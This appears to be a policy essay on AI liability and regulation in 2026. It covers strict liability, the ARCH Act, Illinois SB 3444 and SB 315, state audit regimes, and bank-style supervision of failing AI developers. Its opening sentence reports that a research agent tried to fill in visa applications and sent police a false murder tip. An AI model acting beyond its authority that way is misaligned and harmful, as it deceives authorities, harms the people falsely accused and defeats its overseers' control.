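By October 2026, strict liability was being discussed well beyond law journals. Kahn (2026) wrote *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* just after Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators from both parties were pushing for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced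 models.

Criminal liability could deter people who have too little money for damages to matter. A founder with worthless shares, for example, can still go to prison. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent or recklessness, though, and a founder who sincerely underestimated the danger might be guilty of neither.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but argues that other rules are still needed. Some supporters of liability want it to replace regulation. Failing companies are a good reason to side with Marcus, because a regulator can stop a company even if it has too little money to pay court-ordered damages.

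Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for harm done through a customer's product may prefer to run that product itself so that it can control the safeguards.

The effect on open models depends on whom the law makes liable. If only the company operating a model were liable, developers could avoid liability by publishing the weights and letting others run them. The ARCH Act would prevent this by making a developer that releases weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them or of models derived from them. The developer couldn't limit its liability by correcting or withdrawing the model, because other people would have copies.

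That would give a company like Meta or Amazon a strong reason to keep its weights private. It would do much less to deter Chinese developers, which make the best open-weight models and may have few assets that an American court could seize. It would least deter a failing startup, which wouldn't exist for most of the five years. The law could therefore leave only open models whose makers couldn't pay for the harm they cause.

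In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that whether AI is open source shouldn't affect liability. He compares special treatment for open-source AI with the old rule that charities didn't have to pay for injuries they caused, which courts have largely abandoned. His argument is about the ordinary duty to take care, so it doesn't require strict liability. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, takes a middle course by covering AI software but excluding open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

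### A bill to shield developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have moved the law in the opposite direction by removing damages for the largest disasters rather than capping them. It covered harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if they involved weapons of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention. If a developer had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model, it would have owed nothing unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

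Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons and had been silent on the safe harbor. This is hard to accept at face value, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill stalled on May 22, when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026).

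The shield would have affected the healthy company in the example but not the failing one, whose shareholders lose everything in a disaster with or without it. Suppose the shield let the healthy company survive a disaster as if the release had only flopped. Its shareholders would then gain 6 on average from the release instead of 3.65. Like the failing company's shareholders, they would have no reason to pay for the month of testing, because a flop and a disaster would cost them the same. The duty to follow a published protocol would have limited this effect, but each developer would have written its own protocol.

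### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

OpenAI now supports a stricter Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Legislators modeled it largely on California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents.

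| Law | In force from | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws makes it easier for victims to collect damages. SB 53 imposes no liability on developers for what happens after release, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The Illinois act bars private lawsuits brought under it and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

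The fines are tiny compared with what a desperate company could gain. Shareholders of the failing developer expected $8 billion from the release, 8,000 times the largest fine for a first violation. They also wouldn't really bear the fine, because an insolvent company pays with its creditors' money.

The audits are more promising because they don't depend on money. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor has to assess whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out its safety rules, so the auditor should notice if the company has dismissed its testers. The act also protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and employees of a failing company may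 be the first to see one.

A company can run out of money in the months between annual audits. The auditor also checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, which the developer can weaken without anyone's approval. It only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

New York legislators dropped audits from the RAISE Act after industry opposition, according to Transformer. California has started to build a supply of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes new laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess models.

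OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 as well. An expert told Fortune (2026) in August that strengthening it might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. As in Texas, stronger rules might push out companies that were already weak, including some careful ones.

Federal policy has relied mostly on cooperation. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no penalties. In October the White House ordered frontier developers to immediately disclose incidents involving rogue AI and to help the organizations affected. Kahn called the order the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

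The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). That power would work even on insolvent companies. A half-tested model may not meet the bill's standard, because nobody yet knows what it can do. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A review before each release would help more than an emergency power if the government could block the release until the review was complete.

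### Closer supervision as a company weakens

California, New York and Illinois don't supervise a developer more closely when it runs short of money. They may even supervise it less, because the main duties in their laws apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. If a developer's revenue fell from $600 million in 2028 to $400 million in 2029, its duty to pay for an Illinois audit would end in 2030. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the Illinois act's main fines apply only to large developers. A lagging developer with a rich parent company would stay covered, because the parent's revenue counts too.

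Illinois would learn of a sale because large developers must file a statement listing their main owners and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. The statement doesn't cover the developer's debts or cash, and the state can't use it to block a buyer.

Bank supervisors, by contrast, must act as a bank's capital falls, under a law Congress passed in 1991 after the savings and loan crisis. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left after the bank had paid its debts. A bank that drops below the minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its equity falls to 2% of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to put it into receivership, so that they take control while the owners still have something to lose.

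Timing would matter for AI developers too, because shareholders in the worked example wanted to gamble well before the company was insolvent. A rule that took effect only at insolvency would come too late.

Regulators could tie closer supervision to the ratio of a developer's available cash to its bills due in the next year. A capital ratio would be a poor trigger and easier to dispute, since investors' estimates of an AI company's value can change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a few months. In September 2026, Anthropic had about twice as much liquidity as its commitments required over the following twelve months. A developer whose ratio fell below one might have to accept a resident inspector, report any cuts to its safety staff, and get approval before each release.

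Such a trigger could also do harm. If customers and lenders learned that a developer had tripped it, they might leave and turn a cash shortage into a collapse. Bank supervisors avoid some of this by keeping their ratings confidential. But their rules sometimes fail, as when Silicon Valley Bank met its official capital requirements until shortly before depositors fled in March 2023.

New York may be best placed to try something similar, because the office that oversees the RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

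### Paying for an orderly closure

Large American banks also have to write "living wills", plans for closing without wider damage. An equivalent plan for an AI developer would specify who guards the weights after the security staff leave, how long the filters keep running, which buyers are acceptable, and when to delete a model rather than sell it. The three state laws don't require such a plan, and neither does the ARCH Act or Friedman's scheme.

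They don't require developers to set money aside for safeguards either. Nuclear operators have to set money aside for dismantling their reactors, generally in trusts they don't control. An AI safeguard fund would need the same protection, or creditors could claim it if the developer went bankrupt. Unlike protected deferred pay, the fund wouldn't encourage managers to gamble, since the money could never go to them or to shareholders.

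A fund could also pay for tests that a desperate company can no longer afford, though shareholders might still object to the delay. Regulators would need to collect the money while the developer was still rich, when collecting it would seem least necessary.
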